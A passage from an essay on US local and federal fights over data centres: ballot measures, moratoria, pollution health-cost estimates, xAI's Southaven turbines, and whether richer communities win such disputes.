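The issue reached many ballots in the midterm elections of 3 November. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that by the day after the election Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres and chosen tighter control in 46 of them. These results overstate national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have organised. But polls also show limited support. In a September 2025 survey by the news site Heatmap, only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby.

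City councils are more divided. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie in October, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned very large data centres although nobody had applied to build one. A city gives up almost nothing with a ban like that, so it is weak evidence of how much residents would sacrifice for quiet and clean air.

The federal government, by contrast, has tried to get data centres built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants that supply them. That September the EPA said it would let companies start building the non-polluting parts of a plant before they had an air permit, although a permit is harder to refuse once construction has begun.

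### Estimates of the harm to health

Most data centres take their power from the grid, so much of their pollution comes from distant power stations, where people living nearby may never have heard of the data centres. Han and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this harm in *The Unpaid Toll*. They estimated how much electricity American data centres would use, and what the power stations and backup generators supplying it would emit. They then used COBRA, an EPA model, to estimate how the pollutants would spread between counties and how many people would fall ill or die as a result. Finally, they gave each illness and death a dollar value.

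On the highest estimate, by 2030 the pollution would cause about 1,300 early deaths a year and cost more than $20 billion. Almost all of that cost comes from the deaths, which total about $18.5 billion at the $14.2 million per death that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses. The EPA no longer puts a dollar value on such deaths, so its cost-benefit analyses would leave out most of the $20 billion.

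The estimate is uncertain at every step. It depends on a forecast of rapid growth in demand and on how clean the grid will be in 2030. COBRA is a quick screening tool that simplifies wind and chemistry and cannot show effects on a particular street. For Virginia's backup generators, Han and colleagues assumed emissions at a tenth of what the permits allow and estimated a health cost of $220 to $300 million a year. If the generators emit a hundredth of the permitted amount, the cost is about a tenth as large.

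Technology companies can also object that they buy enough wind and solar power to match their use. These purchases help if they lead to new wind farms, but they don't clean the air beside a gas plant that still runs when the wind drops. A pollution forecast based on the ordinary grid can be too low if companies install their own gas turbines with weak pollution controls, as xAI did.

### The case for building

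Mississippi's governor defends the Southaven project as a $20 billion investment that brings jobs (Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*). xAI says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers, and is replacing the temporary turbines as fast as it can. In Memphis, it has started building an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, which can cool computers in place of drinking water. The city council decided to reserve a quarter of its property tax from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles.

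A company that builds its own power plant may also spare other customers the cost. Harress reports that in Louisiana the power company Entergy has backed away from its promise that customers won't have to help pay for the lines and power stations serving another huge data centre. In Southaven, the plant protects other people's bills but stands half a mile from residents' homes.

If a $20 billion project earns 10 per cent a year, a year's delay costs $2 billion. That is $200,000 for each of the 10,000 people in the noise case, far more than most of them could pay for a year of quiet. It is still $2,000 each if divided among the million people who live around Memphis and share its air. A regulator who only added up dollars would probably have let xAI start at once and made it fit silencers and better filters, which cost much less than delay. That is close to what happened, except that the filters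 came late.

Under the Clean Air Act, regulators consider cost when they choose a large plant's pollution controls, but the plant needs its permit before construction starts, however much money the builder loses by waiting. If it is enforced, a rule like this protects people whose combined spending is small compared with the project's.

### Whether richer places win

If the income-effect account explained these disputes, richer places would object more and win more often, and projects would gradually move to poorer ones. Some cases fit this pattern. Boxtown is poor, and its residents breathed exhaust from unpermitted turbines for a year. Edmond, a well-off suburb of Oklahoma City, voted unanimously in November to extend its moratorium.

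Income doesn't always predict whether a place keeps data centres out. Marshalltown, Iowa, also paused applications, though incomes there are below the state average. Southaven is in one of the richest counties in Mississippi, but objectors there still lost. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the highest median household income of any American county and more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world. It collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them, and it approved them automatically on suitable land until 2025. Richer people may want quiet more, but Loudoun's residents accepted a great deal of noise in exchange for lower taxes.

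The ballot results can't settle the matter either, because 46 of the 47 places voted the same way, which leaves almost no difference for income to explain. The NAACP's complaint gives the racial make-up of the area around the turbines (Southaven is about 39 per cent Black, and neighbouring Horn Lake more than half) but not its income. Han and colleagues found that poorer communities bear a heavier burden from generating data centres' power, but a community can be poor because it has long had power stations nearby. A proper test would cover every site developers considered and compare incomes where they built with incomes where they didn't.

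Who has the power to decide seems to matter more than income. Opponents mostly won where a city or county controlled the land and its own voters chose the council. In Southaven, a state board made the decision about the air, and the governor wanted the investment. Some of the smoke drifts into Tennessee, whose residents have no vote in Mississippi, and the Memphis moratorium can't restrict turbines across the state line. In Boyce's terms, the neighbours had little power over the people who decided.

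Blocking a data centre in one place may also just move the problem elsewhere. When Tucson's city council rejected a data centre called Project Blue in August 2025, the developer went ahead with plans to build it outside the city limits.

Southaven tests the political route when the builder is in a hurry and the government wants what it is building. It can't show what would happen in an economy where people had lost their influence, because the neighbours in all these disputes still have homes, votes and access to courts, and the executives who decide to build are people whom a judge can fine.

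The pressure comes largely from speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that people can keep correcting a machine's target holds only if the world changes slowly compared with the time people need to react. xAI installed its first 27 turbines in about five months, while the NAACP's lawsuit took six and a half months to get past a motion to dismiss. The last of the temporary turbines may be gone before any court decides whether they were legal.
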